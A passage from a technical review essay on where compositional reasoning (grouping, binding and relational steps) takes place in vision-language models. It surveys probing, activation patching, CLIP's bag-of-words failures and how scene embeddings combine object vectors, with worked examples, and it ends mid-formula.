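# Where compositional reasoning happens in multimodal AI: language models, vision encoders, or both

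## Compositional reasoning and the parts of a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts. Most VLMs join two networks, a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and the language model uses those vectors and the user's question to write the answer. Researchers commonly assume that the encoder extracts features and the language model reasons about them.

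Compositional reasoning is a good test of that assumption because researchers can look for each of its steps separately. It means reaching an answer by combining parts (objects, attributes, relations, words) according to their arrangement, in a way that also works for new combinations.

Suppose a picture shows a red square to the left of a blue circle, and the question is "What colour is the shape left of the circle?" The answer is red, and getting there takes five operations:

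1. Group the small regions of the picture into objects, so that some regions make up one shape, some make up another and the rest are background.
2. Bind each colour to its shape: red goes with the square, blue with the circle.
3. Find the object that the question names, the circle.
4. Find what is to the left of it, the square.
5. Read off the square's colour.

Swapping the two colours leaves a square, a circle, something red and something blue in the picture, but changes the right answer to blue. A list of colours and shapes is therefore not enough. The system has to represent which features belong to the same object, and researchers call this binding. The method also has to work for new combinations of features. Someone who can solve this puzzle can solve it for a purple triangle left of a grey star without ever having seen a purple triangle.

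### How a standard model processes the picture

The encoder in most current VLMs is a vision transformer (ViT), which first cuts the image into patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. A red square 64 pixels wide that lines up with the grid fills 16 of them. A learned matrix turns each patch's pixel values into a vector, and the network adds information about the patch's position. At this stage each vector describes only its own patch, so none of them represents the shape of the whole square, although 16 of them represent its color.

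Attention is the step in which patches exchange information. In each layer the network computes three vectors from every patch i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then updates patch i with a weighted average of the values of all patches:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A patch on one edge of the square can take in information from patches on the other edges, and after enough layers its vector may contain information about the whole shape. The architecture therefore allows grouping and binding inside the encoder, but only experiments can show whether training produces them.

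Next, a small network called the projector (or connector) maps the encoder's vectors into the input space of the language model, which is called the VLM's language backbone. The mapped vectors are the visual tokens. In the notation of *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026), an encoder E turns the image X into patch features U = E(X), a connector C turns those into visual tokens V = C(U), and a language model L predicts the answer token by token from V and the embedded text T. The backbone is also a transformer, so the visual tokens keep changing from layer to layer inside it. The term "visual stream" covers all the computation at image positions, in both the encoder and the backbone.

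According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 combines a 550-million-parameter ViT with a backbone of about 29 billion parameters. The ViT uses 16-pixel patches and supplies the backbone with at most 1,120 visual tokens per image. The developers kept the encoder's weights frozen while they trained the rest of the model.

The formula U = E(X) does not include the question, so a standard encoder produces the same vectors for a given picture whether the user asks about the circle, the square or the background. Much of the argument about where reasoning happens depends on this.

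The same limit usually applies in the backbone. Language models of this kind use a causal mask, so each token can attend only to tokens before it. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) describes the typical VLM input order as system text, then visual tokens, then the question. In that order, visual tokens cannot attend to the question in any layer. Anthropic's *Vision* documentation for the Claude models recommends putting images before text, and *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports that most model cards do the same.

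Abhinandan and colleagues also tested how placing the question before or after the image affects the visual tokens of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM. They compared the tokens in each case with those for the image alone. With the question after the image, the mean cosine similarity was 0.91, and they attribute the small difference to the system text before the image. With the question first, the mean was 0.86, and the most affected patches fell as low as 0.62. The question therefore does alter the visual tokens when the attention mask allows them to attend to it, but the answers got worse. On NaturalBench, a benchmark that credits a group of related questions only if the model gets all of them right, the score fell from 0.351 to 0.270, because the position that produces the answer hardly attended to a question so far back. Three of the four other VLMs in the study also scored lower on NaturalBench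 with the question first.

In the recommended order, every computation that depends on the question takes place at text positions in the language backbone, so finding the circle has to happen there. Grouping and binding could happen there or anywhere upstream.

### Models built differently

Some encoders do receive text. *Steerable Visual Representations* (Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues, 2026), for example, adds layers to a frozen ViT in which the patches attend to a written prompt.

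Other models, such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, have no separate vision encoder. In this model, a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters replaces the 550-million-parameter ViT, and patches of 48 by 48 pixels enter the language model almost raw. Any grouping of patches has to happen in the same layers that process text, so saying that compositional reasoning happens "in the language model" is ambiguous.

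Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, studied the early layers of an encoder-free model by giving it the same photographs with no caption, the right caption or a wrong one. The text came before the image, so the visual tokens could attend to it. Even so, the visual tokens stayed almost identical across the three conditions until layer 12 of 48, then diverged quickly. The team next ran text, image and sound through the early layers separately before merging them, and got the same accuracy on a question-answering task as with joint processing from the start. The first quarter of the network evidently works as an encoder, although it wasn't designed as one. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched families of models with and without an encoder and reached a similar conclusion,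 finding that the shallow layers take over the visual encoding when there is no encoder.

A pretrained encoder still helps, at least in small models. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) measured prediction loss on the same text with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled, and with a uniform grey image. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. With shuffled patches, a 323-million-parameter decoder's loss with and without an encoder differed by at most 0.04 nats on five of six image types. The encoder's advantage appeared only when the arrangement was intact. On document images, shuffling the patches raised the loss by 0.70 nats with the encoder and 0.06 without. Most of that effect comes from reading, which depends on letter order, so it does not show that the encoder computes "left of". It does show that a pretrained encoder supplies information about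 arrangement that the decoder alone had not learned to extract after 40 billion training tokens. Larger encoder-free models do learn to extract it. On the same documents, shuffling raised the loss by 0.53 to 0.76 nats for the public encoder-free models tested, including Gemma 4 12B, and by 0.65 to 0.82 nats for recent models with encoders.

Other models produce images. *Tuna-2* (2026) describes one that answers in text and also generates pictures directly as pixels. Video models do this over many frames, so the steps in solving a puzzle can be images.

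### The assumption and its grounds

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on VLMs, calls the language model the main "reasoning engine" of the standard design. Most other explicit statements of this view come from people who dispute it. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* describes a common assumption that reasoning resides in language models, while vision foundation models serve as feature extractors. Vision foundation models, such as CLIP and DINOv2, are encoders pretrained on very many images and reused for many tasks. Han, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaLoop*, say much the same about how most VLMs treat their encoders, and build one that processes the image repeatedly, guided by the question.

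Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, object on different grounds. They call the dominant design "perception-then-reasoning" and count Gemini, Kimi k1.5 and Qwen3-VL among its examples. They accept that these models reason in the language part, but argue that this is the wrong place because the evidence needed to decide, for example, whether two line segments cross is lost before the reasoning starts. If they are right, the assumption is true of current models and also explains some of those models' failures.

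The best argument for the assumption is based on how the model is wired. An encoder without access to the question cannot select the circle, because it has no information that the circle matters. This is close to a proof for operations 3 and 5 in the example. It doesn't apply to grouping and binding, which do not need the question, and it doesn't settle where the comparison in operation 4 happens. An encoder could work out which object is further left in every pair without the question. Ten objects make 45 pairs, but the encoder would not have to store 45 relations. It could record each object's horizontal position, and the backbone could work out any of the relations from those positions. Some of operation 4 would still count as the backbone's reasoning, but a good deal less than the assumption suggests.

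The other good argument is that language models already reason without any image. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 89.2% on the 2026 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, without using tools or its vision encoder. Such a model can easily answer questions about how shapes are arranged when it is given the sentence "a red square is to the left of a blue circle". If the language model already has this ability, the simplest guess is that the VLM uses it on images too.

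But that sentence already has the shapes grouped and the colours bound. The argument works to the extent that the visual tokens amount to such a description, and it leaves open which part of the system produced it. The argument is most convincing for images that reduce easily to symbols. Chen and colleagues estimated how much training compute encoder-free models would need to catch up with encoder-based ones on various kinds of material. The estimates were lowest for scientific figures and charts, and much higher for photographs with captions, screenshots and scanned text. They attribute the differences to how much of each task is language and reasoning once the model has extracted the content.

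Gemma 4's language backbone has over fifty times as many parameters as its vision encoder, but I would not treat that as strong evidence that the backbone does the compositional reasoning. Most of the backbone's parameters are used for text, and nobody has shown that grouping image patches requires billions of parameters.

Correct answers don't show where compositional reasoning happens, because a model can often produce them without using the image. Ge and colleagues trained an encoder-free model whose loss on document images fell by 0.83 nats over the course of training, but replacing the image with a grey one never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats. Almost all of the improvement was in predicting language. Measurements inside the network are needed to tell whether a VLM that answers "red" to the question about the circle has compared two shapes or has learned that "red" is a common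 answer to questions about colour.

### Probing and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to test whether some piece of information is readable from them. The usual kind is linear:

y = Wh + b

The vector h comes from a chosen layer and position, for instance a patch inside the square. W is a matrix with one row per possible answer (red, blue, green and so on), b is a vector of constants, and the largest entry of y gives the probe's prediction. Training adjusts only W and b, not the model. If the probe then predicts the right colour for pictures outside its training set, the colour is decodable at that layer and position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. It reports that this method flourished in 2016–2019, when it produced a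 large catalogue of what models' vectors contain.

A good score can be misleading because the probe may have learned the task itself from its training data. The standard check is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the resulting measure, selectivity, as the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control.

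The more serious trouble is that the model may not use what the probe finds, a question that early work largely took for granted, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) has an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three hidden values:

h₁ = i + j, h₂ = i + j + k, h₃ = k

The network's output is 0·h₁ + 1·h₂ + 0·h₃. For the input (2, 3, 4), the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, so the output is 9. A probe on h₁ recovers i + j perfectly, and a probe on h₃ recovers k. But the output weights on h₁ and h₃ are zero, so the network does not add two of the numbers first and then add the third, although the probe results might suggest that it does.

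Activation patching exposes the mistake. The researcher runs the model on one input x, replaces an internal vector with the one that the model computed for another input x′, and lets the rest of the computation continue. In the notation that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use for interventions, with f for the model:

y_patched = f(x; do(h := h(x′)))

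In the toy network, the input x′ = (1, 1, 1) makes h₁ equal to 2 and h₂ equal to 3. Patching h₁ leaves the output at 9, while patching h₂ changes it to 3, so only h₂ is causally used.

For the picture of two shapes, x′ could be the same scene with a green square. At a given layer, the researcher copies the vectors at the square's 16 patches from the green run into the red run and checks whether the answer changes from "red" to "green". As a control, the researcher patches the same number of background positions. Repeating this layer by layer shows roughly when the colour information has moved to other tokens, because patching the square's positions has no effect from then on.

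Probing and patching can also give different results in full-sized multimodal models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports near-perfect probe scores at every layer of two models, Chameleon-7B and the image-understanding path of BAGEL. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along a single direction at the layer of interest had the intended effect. In BAGEL, intervening on a single direction or a larger subspace did not have a selective effect. The paper interprets this to mean that the information in BAGEL is entangled with the model's general capacity, so changing it disturbs everything else.

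Patching also has weaknesses. If a patch has no effect, the model may store a second copy of the information elsewhere. A patch that works shows, as Joshi and colleagues put it, that intervening at this point changes the output under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is *the* mechanism, or that the effect will hold for other inputs.

### Four tests for a claim that a component reasons

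The least demanding test is decodability. It needs a baseline, because some information is already in the input. A probe can decode "red" from a red patch before the first attention layer, which is not evidence that the encoder computed anything. But if a probe can decode "this patch belongs to a square" at layer 10 and the same probe fails on the raw patches, the layers in between computed something.

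Causal use is harder to establish. Swapping the component's vectors has to change the answer in the predicted way, and control swaps have to leave the answer unchanged. Even these results do not establish what role the component plays. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that a part of a network can matter for the output, contain decodable information and pass a remove-and-restore check without playing the role that researchers name it after.

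Testing a model on new combinations helps distinguish composing from remembering. Eight colours and eight shapes give 64 coloured shapes and 4,032 ways to put two different ones side by side, few enough for a large network to memorise. Researchers therefore withhold some combinations from training, such as every purple triangle, while still showing purple things and triangles separately. The component being studied has to work on the withheld cases, and not just the final answer. For example, a patch that moves "red" from one object to another should also move "purple" onto a triangle. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports a mechanism in VLMs that looks suited to this, which uses locations in visual space to bind features, whatever the features are. Nobody can be sure which combinations are missing from billions of web images, so clean versions of this test mostly need models trained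 from scratch on artificial pictures.

The most demanding test is whether the system forms an intermediate result and then operates on it. In the example, the intermediate result would be "the object in question is the circle", and the operation would be finding its left-hand neighbour. Picture A shows, from left to right, a red square, a blue circle and a yellow triangle, and the question is what colour is immediately left of the circle. The answer is red. Picture B shows a green star, a purple circle and a white triangle, and the question is what colour is immediately left of the triangle. The answer is purple. The experimenter then copies into the run on A only the state from B that supposedly means "the object in question is the triangle". If the model has a separate step that finds the left-hand neighbour of whatever object that state represents, it should answer "blue", the colour left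 of the triangle in picture A. Blue is not the answer to either original question. If the state merely carried B's answer, the model would answer "purple", and if the model ignored the state, it would still answer "red".

Few studies go that far. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* reports the expected kind of sequence in a vision transformer that receives the question: binding, then locating the object, then matching the answer. Patching results support this. In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) tested four ordinary VLMs on questions that combine several visual judgments, such as which features go together and how many objects there are. They found that the models could make the individual judgments without writing out their reasoning, and that intervening on the corresponding states could affect the answer. This is good evidence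 that the models causally use those states, though an intervention that changes the answer to a predicted third value, like "blue" above, would be stronger evidence.

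## How vision encoders group patches into objects and bind attributes to them

Grouping and binding are the two operations that do not depend on the question about the image. Researchers have mostly tested grouping on the vectors of individual patches, and binding on the single vector that encoders such as CLIP use to summarise a whole image.

### Grouping: the same-object signal

A patch is the smallest unit in a ViT, so the network can represent an object larger than one patch only as a relation between patches. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest such relation, which they call IsSameObject and which holds when two patches belong to the same object. They ran encoders on photographs from ADE20K, a dataset with hand-drawn outlines of objects, and trained probes on pairs of patch vectors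 at each layer.

An ordinary linear probe cannot work here, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. It would give a pair of patches (x, y) the score Wx + Wy + b. Take two patches x and x′ from the red square and two patches y and y′ from the blue circle. Then

score(x, x′) + score(y, y′) = score(x, y) + score(x′, y′)

because both sides contain the same terms. Whatever W is, the same-object pairs score no higher on average than the mixed pairs. Li and colleagues therefore used a quadratic probe, which multiplies the two vectors together:

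IsSameObject(x, y) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ project the patch vectors into a much smaller space, the dot product compares them there, and σ turns the result into a probability. If the projection sends the square's patches to (1, 0) and the circle's to (0, 1), the dot product is 1 for two patches from the same shape and 0 otherwise. Attention scores are also dot products of projected vectors, so the encoder's next layer could directly use a relation stored in this form.

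On DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe predicted whether two patches belonged to the same object with 90.2% accuracy about three quarters of the way through the network. Always answering "different" would give 72.6%, because most pairs of patches come from different objects, and the probe removed about 64% of the remaining errors. It also beat probes that first sorted each patch into an object class, such as "car", and then compared the classes, so the signal contains more than object class.

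The strength of the signal depends on how the developers trained the encoder:

| Encoder | Training task | Best accuracy | Depth of best layer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give consistent outputs for altered views of an image | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Supervised ViT-L | Name the main object in an image | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Match images to captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

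MAE, the masked autoencoder, is a useful control. It is also a large ViT, but the same kind of probe trained on it scored only 3.7 points above the baseline. The probe therefore did not learn the task from the training pairs alone, and the transformer architecture does not produce the signal automatically. Li and colleagues suggest that the other training tasks produce it because captions and class labels pull together the patches of whatever they name, and because altered views of a photograph contain the same objects. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

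The team also altered the signal at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large by shuffling the component of each patch vector that the probe uses among the patches of the image. They then retrained a segmentation head, a small network that outlines objects, on the altered vectors. The overlap between its outlines and the true outlines of individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINO's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Giving every patch the average component of its object instead raised the overlap to 37.0%.

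This evidence goes beyond decodability, but according to the paper's limitations section, the study does not establish a causal relationship between object binding and downstream performance. That caution is right because the shuffle also moves anything else the component contains, such as texture or position. Outlining objects is also so similar to grouping patches that the result provides little evidence about how a VLM answers questions. Even inside the encoder, attention weights correlated only modestly with the same-object score, at 0.16 and 0.20 in the middle layers shown.

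### The signal weakens with distance

Two patches drawn at random from one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, checked this by measuring how often the probe links two patches of the same object at each distance, while holding the object's size roughly constant. The curve fits

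P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches. The first term is a local part that shrinks to 37% of its value over each stretch of λ patches, and c is a floor that does not depend on distance. On COCO, another dataset of photographs with outlined objects, the probability for DINOv3 fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 beyond fifteen patches, with λ about 5.5 and c about 0.43. CLIP gave similar values, 7.6 and 0.42. MAE had almost no signal to measure.

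The red square in the example is 4 patches wide, so the centres of its opposite corner patches are 3√2 (about 4.2) patch widths apart, and the local part still links them. Between opposite edges of an object 20 patches wide, the local part falls to under 3% of its starting value, so the probe has little other signal to use besides the floor.

Singal acknowledges that the falloff by itself is close to what anyone would expect, since neighbouring patches tend to look alike. The size of the drop also depends on the probe, and in DINOv3 it ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 across three probe types. The floor is more informative because it seems to reflect the object's class. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating patches from different objects when the objects belonged to the same class than when their classes differed. A plain similarity measure on the same vectors showed a gap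 of only 5 to 6 points. Matching the pairs for distance or object size did not remove the gap.

These two components explain several failures that are not apparent from the 90% figure. Accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more, because large objects contain many distant pairs. Two chairs in one scene are harder to separate than a chair and a table, because the floor links them by class. The probe also groups a part with its whole, such as a mug's handle with the mug, as readily as it groups two patches of the mug. Occlusion made no real difference once Singal matched the objects for size.

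The two studies conflict on what happens in the last layers. In a test image with three red cars and a red boat, Li and colleagues found that the signal distinguished individual cars in the middle layers of DINOv2, then shifted towards grouping all the cars together. Singal measured thousands of objects and found that confusion between objects of the same class peaked at 13.5 points halfway through DINOv2 and fell to 4.0 at the output. Neither result settles the question, because the first comes from one test image and Singal sampled only four layers per model. The answer matters for VLMs because the backbone receives the output of whichever late layer the developers chose.

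### The case against encoders: CLIP as a bag of words

An encoder can group patches correctly and still fail to represent which colour goes with which shape, and CLIP is the standard example. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that each produce one vector, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors is the score for how well a caption fits an image. Training raises the score of true pairs and lowers the score of mismatched ones.

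Given an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP scores the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle" about as highly as the correct one. It behaves as if images and captions were bags of words, meaning lists of concepts with no record of how they go together. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, repeated this test on three sets of artificial two-object scenes. CLIP chose the correct caption over the swapped one 56%, 51% and 50% of the time; guessing would give 50%. On ARO, a 2023 benchmark of real photographs with rearranged captions, it scored 63% on both attributes and relations.

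Winoground (2022) is stricter. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal benchmarks, it has 400 examples and tests distinctions such as "the dog chasing the cat" versus "the cat chasing the dog". Each example has two images and two captions made of the same words. A model gets credit only if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other, and each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other. Random scoring would earn credit on one example in six, or 16.7%. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports 8.75% for CLIP and 10.75% for SigLIP 2, a newer encoder of the same type.

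A near-bag-of-words model should score below chance. If both captions have almost the same vector, the image that scores higher with one caption will also score higher with the other, and the model fails the example.

*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) used a more forgiving rule, under which an example passes if the correct pairing of images and captions has the higher total score. Suppose image 1 scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 with the other, while image 2 scores 0.32 with its own and 0.31 with the other. The first caption scores higher with image 2 than with image 1, so the example fails under the strict rule. But the correct pairing totals 0.62 and the wrong one 0.59, so it passes under the new rule. SigLIP-B16's score rose from 10.25% to 67% on Winoground, and from 30.33% to 88% on ColorSwap, a similar benchmark in which the colour words change places.

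Much of the jump comes from the chance level rising from one in six to one in two, but some of it is real. A true bag-of-words model would give both captions identical scores, so the totals would always tie and it could do no better than 50%. SigLIP's 88% therefore means its scores contain information about which colour goes with which object. This information doesn't show up under the strict rule because its effect on the scores is smaller than the differences in how high each image or caption scores overall.

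These tests are no longer as hard for complete VLMs as they were. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025 and now several generations old, scored 69.75% on Winoground under the strict rule and 91.08% on ColorSwap. Under the forgiving rule, it scored 91.38% on Winoground. That is above the human estimate of 85.5%, but the human estimate used the strict rule. The failures come from pairing two separate encoders, and not every system that uses one of those encoders has them.

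Training explains a good part of them. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) proves that a scorer blind to pairings comes within ε of the best possible training loss, where, apart from an exponential tail term,

ε ≤ (π + π_impl) · log 2

Here π is the share of training comparisons in which the wrong caption is a swapped version of the right one, and π_impl is the share in which this happens by accident. If the two add up to one in a thousand, learning to bind can reduce the loss by at most about 0.0007. The paper also measured the text encoders of 18 deployed models and found that swapping a caption's attributes moves its vector only 25 to 35% as far as the geometry allows, so training left most of the capacity to represent the difference unused.

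A different explanation is that individual neurons in the vision encoder mix several features. Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, recorded the activity of 24,576 neurons in CLIP's image encoder on 500 pictures of simple coloured shapes. Many of the selective neurons responded to several features, including one in the 16th block that responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. Pairs of features that shared more neurons also lay closer together in CLIP's output vectors, and the researchers conclude that this mixing is a key bottleneck for binding.

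The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. The paper describes the correlation as weak and leaves a more direct causal link to future work. Its error measure is how often an image vector lies nearest to the average for the wrong single feature, so it captures failures to recognise features, not failures to bind them. Even perfectly clean neurons would not solve binding, because one neuron per colour and one per shape would still give only a list of features.

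### The reply: binding within one modality

Matching a caption to an image requires binding in the image vector, binding in the caption vector, and a way to compare the two. A failure could come from any of these. Koishigarina and colleagues tested the two vectors separately. They froze CLIP and trained a linear probe for each kind of object, such as cubes, to predict that object's colour from the image vector alone. In two-object scenes from CLEVR, a set of rendered images of simple solids, the probes were right 96% of the time, against 12% for guessing among eight colours. On PUG:SPARE, which has photorealistic scenes with two coloured animals, accuracy was 95%. Probes on the text vectors were right almost every time.

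A bag of words is a fairer baseline than guessing, because a probe can still name the cube's colour half the time if a vector records only that red and blue are present. The team therefore trained control encoders to recognise every attribute without linking it to an object. Probes on the control image vectors reached 66%, well below CLIP and not far above 50%. Probes on the control text vectors reached 85%, so the evidence for binding in CLIP's text vectors is weaker.

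The probes also worked in crowded scenes, though their accuracy on image vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. In another test, a probe had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, where both colours and both shapes are present with or without it. The probe's accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own caption matching stayed at chance.

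If both vectors contain the binding, perhaps they store it along different directions. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this by multiplying the text vector by a single matrix A before comparing it with the image vector:

score = f_image(x) · A f_text(t)

Training the correction A on captions with swapped attributes, while leaving CLIP unchanged, raised accuracy at choosing the true caption over a swapped one from 58% to 95% on new CLEVR scenes. On ARO, accuracy rose from 63% to 82% for relations, but only from 63% to 69% for attributes. The correction also raised the cosine similarity between the directions that the colour probes use in the image and text vectors from 0.20 to 0.75 on CLEVR.

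So the vectors contain the information, but CLIP's caption matching mostly fails to use it. It is less clear whether the two encoders combine colour and shape by the same rule. CLEVR's eight colours and three shapes make 24 coloured shapes, and in a 768-dimensional space one matrix can map 24 linearly independent vectors to any 24 targets. The matrix A could therefore have learned a separate correspondence for each coloured shape. The test scenes were new only in which objects appeared together, since a cube probe can't identify green unless its training included green cubes.

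### Scene vectors as sums of object vectors

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, worked out how a single vector can hold two bound objects. Their proposal is that the vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object:

f(scene) ≈ u₁ + u₂

They estimated the vector for an object, such as a red cube, by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contain one, either regardless of its position or separately for each position. They measured fit with R², the share of the variation among scene vectors that the sums of object vectors reproduce.

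| Encoder | Scenes | R², one average per object | R², one average per object and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text | Captions | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| CLIP image | PUG:SPARE | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| CLIP image | CLEVR | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| CLIP image | CLEVR-2D (flat shapes) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2 | PUG:SPARE | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| DINOv2 | CLEVR | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DINOv2 | CLEVR-2D (flat shapes) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
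| Untrained image encoder | PUG:SPARE | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The last row matters, because an untrained network already gets about half the variation on PUG:SPARE. Training adds the rest.

If the sum is a good description, it should be possible to exchange one object for another by arithmetic. Take the scene with a red square and a blue circle, and invent some small vectors for it:

- red square: (2, 1, 0)
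- blue circle: (0, 1, 3)
- green square: (1, −1, 2)

The sum for the original scene is (2, 2, 3). Since the fit is not exact, suppose that the encoder's real output is (2.1, 1.9, 3.0). Subtracting the red square and adding the green one gives

(2.1, 1.9, 3.0) − (2, 1, 0) + (1, −1, 2) = (1.1, −0.1, 5.0)

The sum for a green square with a blue circle is (1, 0, 5), which is very close. If no other scene's vector is closer, the swap has worked.

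Uselis and colleagues ran this test with real vectors, counting a swap as successful if the nearest neighbour of the edited vector was the intended scene. With CLIP ViT-B/32 on CLEVR, the swap succeeded every time, and it succeeded 97% of the time when the object vectors came from pictures of a single object. On AI-generated product photographs, which are less regular, the swap succeeded in 68% of cases, with 625 candidate scenes.

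Those CLEVR figures are for scenes whose two objects have nothing in common. When the objects share a feature, as a red cube and a red sphere do, the success rate for editing one of them drops from 100% to 38%. On the flat shapes it drops from 99% to 14%, and DINOv2 shows the same pattern. Results from linear probes on the edited vectors drop less, from 98% to 77% for CLIP on CLEVR. The researchers suspect that overlapping object vectors interfere with each other. Bags of words and bound objects are also easiest to confuse when objects share features, so the sum of object vectors describes the encoder least accurately in the cases that test binding hardest.

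A sum of object vectors is not enough for binding anyway. Suppose each object vector were itself a sum, so that "red square" was red + square. The example scene would then be red + square + blue + circle, and the scene with the colours exchanged would be blue + square + red + circle, the same vector. To tell the scenes apart, an object vector needs a remainder that belongs to the combination:

u(red square) = red + square + m(red square)

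In CLIP's image vectors for PUG:SPARE, sums of separate concepts account for 71% of the variation when the averages allow for position, and sums of objects account for 84%. The part these sums leave out is therefore small, but the probes depend on it. Removing the concept parts from the scene vectors reduced the probes' recognition of single concepts from 94% to 5%, but recognition of whole objects only from 96% to 85%. Removing the object vectors reduced both to nearly zero, while removing the vectors of wrong objects had little effect.

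### Why new combinations fail, and when they do not

A system that composes should compute the remainder for a purple triangle from "purple" and "triangle" by the same rule it uses for every other coloured shape. A system that memorises has a separate remainder for each combination.

To test whether CLIP's scene vectors follow a rule, Uselis and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict them from the colours and shapes of the two objects in each scene, using only some of the possible objects. They then used it to predict the vectors of scenes made entirely of withheld objects and applied probes to the predictions. With more than 30% of the objects in training, the probes identified the right individual colours and shapes over 80% of the time. They identified the right objects at most about 20% of the time, even when the network was large and had trained on 90% of the objects. Two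 other learning methods did no better, and DINOv2's vectors were no easier to predict than CLIP's.

CLIP's image encoder may still have a usable vector for an object that its training data lacked, because the encoder works from pixels, which the predictor never received. The predictor failed only to derive one object's remainder from those of others. This failure suggests an explanation for the caption-matching failures. If neither encoder follows a simple rule, their remainders for "purple triangle" need not agree unless training compared them directly. Uselis and colleagues consider this explanation likely but unproven, and their notion of a simple rule depends on what their predictors can learn.

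Dual encoders can learn to avoid this failure. The same team trained pairs of transformers from scratch on artificial scenes of up to two objects, withheld a known share of all possible objects, and tested the models on scenes made only of withheld objects. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them in training before they recognised new ones reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was usually enough, though with 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance at 30% to nearly perfect at 40%. Most of these scenes were lists of symbols, but encoders trained on pixels gave similar results, even with noise and overlapping squares.

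The models that generalised had learned something close to multiplication. Let ⊙ mean multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and take red = (1, 2), blue = (2, 1), square = (1, 3) and circle = (3, 1). For the original scene,

red ⊙ square + blue ⊙ circle = (1, 6) + (6, 1) = (7, 7)

With the colours exchanged,

blue ⊙ square + red ⊙ circle = (2, 3) + (3, 2) = (5, 5)

Adding the four concepts instead gives (7, 7) for both scenes. The product separates the two scenes and also works for combinations that were not in the training data. If purple is (2, 2) and triangle is (1, 4), a purple triangle is (2, 8), with nothing to memorise beyond the two concepts.

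Uselis and colleagues fitted three such formulas to their models' scene vectors. The first was the sum of concepts alone. The second added a product for each object, as above, and the third instead added a single product over all the concepts of both objects, with separate vectors for first and second position. The third formula fitted best. Across about 500 models, it fitted models better if they were better at recognising new objects. On CLIP and DINOv2, it recovered the concepts but almost none of the objects.

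The paper attributes the success to covering enough of the possible combinations. The training also differed from CLIP's by including wrong answers with swapped attributes. According to *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, an ordinary dual encoder gains little from learning binding because it rarely sees such comparisons. The experiments show that this kind of model can learn a general rule for binding, but they do not show whether wider coverage would be enough without the swapped examples.

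### Patch vectors hold more than the summary vector

The discussion of binding so far concerns a single vector for the whole image. Most VLMs instead use the patch vectors, which contain much more information about binding.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much more. They describe a scene by its object code O, a list that says for every possible object whether it is present. The binding information in a representation Z is the amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about that list:

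B(Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

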